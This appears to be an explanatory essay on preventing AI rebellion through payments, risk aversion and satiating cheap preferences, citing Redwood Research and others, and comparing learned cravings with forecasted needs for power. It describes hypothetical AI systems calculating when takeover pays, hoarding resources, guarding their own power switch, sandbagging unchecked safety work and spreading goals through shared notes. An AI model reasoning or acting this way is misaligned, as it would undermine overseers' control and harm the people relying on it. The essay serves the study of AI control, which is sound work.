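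Whether a payment is enough to prevent rebellion depends on how the agent values larger amounts. Suppose an agent values $x$ units of a resource at $x/(x+1)$, so more is always better but the value never reaches 1. A guaranteed payment of one unit is worth 0.5 to it. A rebellion with a 10% chance of gaining 10,000 units, and otherwise nothing, is worth only about 0.1, so the agent takes the payment. An agent that values every unit equally would rebel, because a 10% chance of 10,000 units is worth 1,000 to it. If the rebellion had a 60% chance of success, both agents would rebel.

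Forethought, a research organisation, proposes making AI systems risk-averse, so that each extra unit of resources matters less to them. A reader objected that such systems would rebel only when they were too powerful to stop, which would deprive people of an early warning. One reply was that paying systems to reveal their own or others' misalignment would provide the warning without the damage.

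A planner that wants computing power for future work might accept secure access instead of a stockpile, but only if it believes the developer will keep the promise, perhaps years later. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that developers can verifiably complete in the near term. Such deals are a better fit for an agent that wants something now than for one that is providing for later needs.

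Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) makes the related proposal that developers give an AI system the unintended things it wants if these are easy to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The essay compares such wants to hunger, which a good person can feel but which might lead almost anyone to steal if they had no other way to eat.

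To set the payment, a developer would offer the system a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, then adjust the payment until the system was roughly indifferent. If all its unintended wants are cheap to satisfy and it is 80% confident that the developer will keep paying, it should try to take over only if it thinks its chance of success is at least 79%.

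How much it takes to satisfy a system can depend on why it wants something. Redwood Research notes that a system that simply wants a high score can be satisfied with few resources, but one that wants the score as a step towards long-term power cannot. In this case, the craving is easier to satisfy than the forecasted need. A craving for as much money as possible would be different, because no amount could satisfy it. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that one insatiable want is enough to make an agent insatiable overall. For example, people who have all the oxygen they need may still want more wealth.

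Satisfying the wants that are easy to satisfy could make matters worse. If they account for 90% of a system's unintended motivation and a drive for power accounts for the other 10%, satisfying them leaves the drive for power as its main unintended motivation, though the system would still risk losing its payments if developers caught it seeking power. Redwood Research also warns that training a system to work hard while receiving payments might make it want more.

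There is little evidence yet that any of this would work. The essay describes two trials in which Claude Opus 4.6 could choose a charity donation as its payment. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It chose reluctantly in one trial and refused in the other.

### Is a craving the milder danger?

A craving may seem less dangerous than a plan for gaining power because it is narrower and easier to notice. Redwood Research partly supports this view in its analysis of what it calls fitness-seekers, AI systems that want to do well in training and evaluation. They are a useful comparison, though a high score isn't a resource. Fitness-seekers often want something that is easy to provide. Each copy cares about its own score, so it has less reason to help other copies. They also tend to reveal themselves early because they have to earn the score now, while a system that wants power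 in the long run can wait.

Redwood Research nevertheless thinks they could contribute to a catastrophe. A system that cares only about its score may do careless work wherever nobody can check it, including in safety research. Outsiders might persuade it to help them by promising it a better score. During a long deployment, one copy might develop a more ambitious goal and spread it to other copies through shared notes. A sufficiently capable system might also decide that taking control was the most reliable way to get what it wanted, even if it wanted something modest. Redwood Research calls this analysis speculative.

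Taking control to secure a score would be a forecasted need that serves a craving, so the two motives can't be ranked by danger without knowing how much the agent wants and how well it can plan. A robot that wants ten packs on its shelf for their own sake can stop at ten. If it wants as many as possible and plans well, it has reason to secure the storeroom, the supplier and its own power switch. Forecasted needs vary just as widely, since one program stops at 8 units of computing and another, calculating digits of pi, may never have enough.

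A forecasted need can be harder to find in advance than a learned craving, because a planner that has never hoarded may start as soon as it learns of a coming shortage. The craving should show up more often in ordinary tests, although a more rewarding task can hide it.

### If locks work against both

A practical objection to all of these distinctions is that an agent without access to a resource can't take it, whatever its motive. Permissions, spending limits and human approval of purchases work without a theory of what the agent wants.

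In a discussion of Turner's essay *Intrinsic power-seeking*, a commenter made the related argument that an agent handling unpredictable tasks for many users should keep some savings and buy a little spare computing, much as people buy insurance. The commenter asked why it would matter if parts of the agent's network produced this behaviour by "intrinsically" wanting power, since a muscle's movement serves a purpose even though the muscle has none of its own.

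Another participant paraphrased Turner as replying that the agent as a whole would want power, and that its behaviour would not be part of a larger plan. The commenter said they did not understand this. Someone else suggested a more concrete difference, that such an agent would tend to seek too much power even when the best strategy called for little. Developers can test for that by checking whether the agent gathers fewer resources as a precaution when the risk falls.

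Access limits should come first, because they don't depend on correctly diagnosing the agent's motive. But an agent needs some resources to be useful, and limits can fail, as they did when a configuration error gave Anthropic's models internet access. The motive matters most when limits fail. If the lock on the warehouse storeroom breaks overnight, a planner that already has enough packs for the morning has no reason to go in, while a robot that wants packs for their own sake may empty the shelves.
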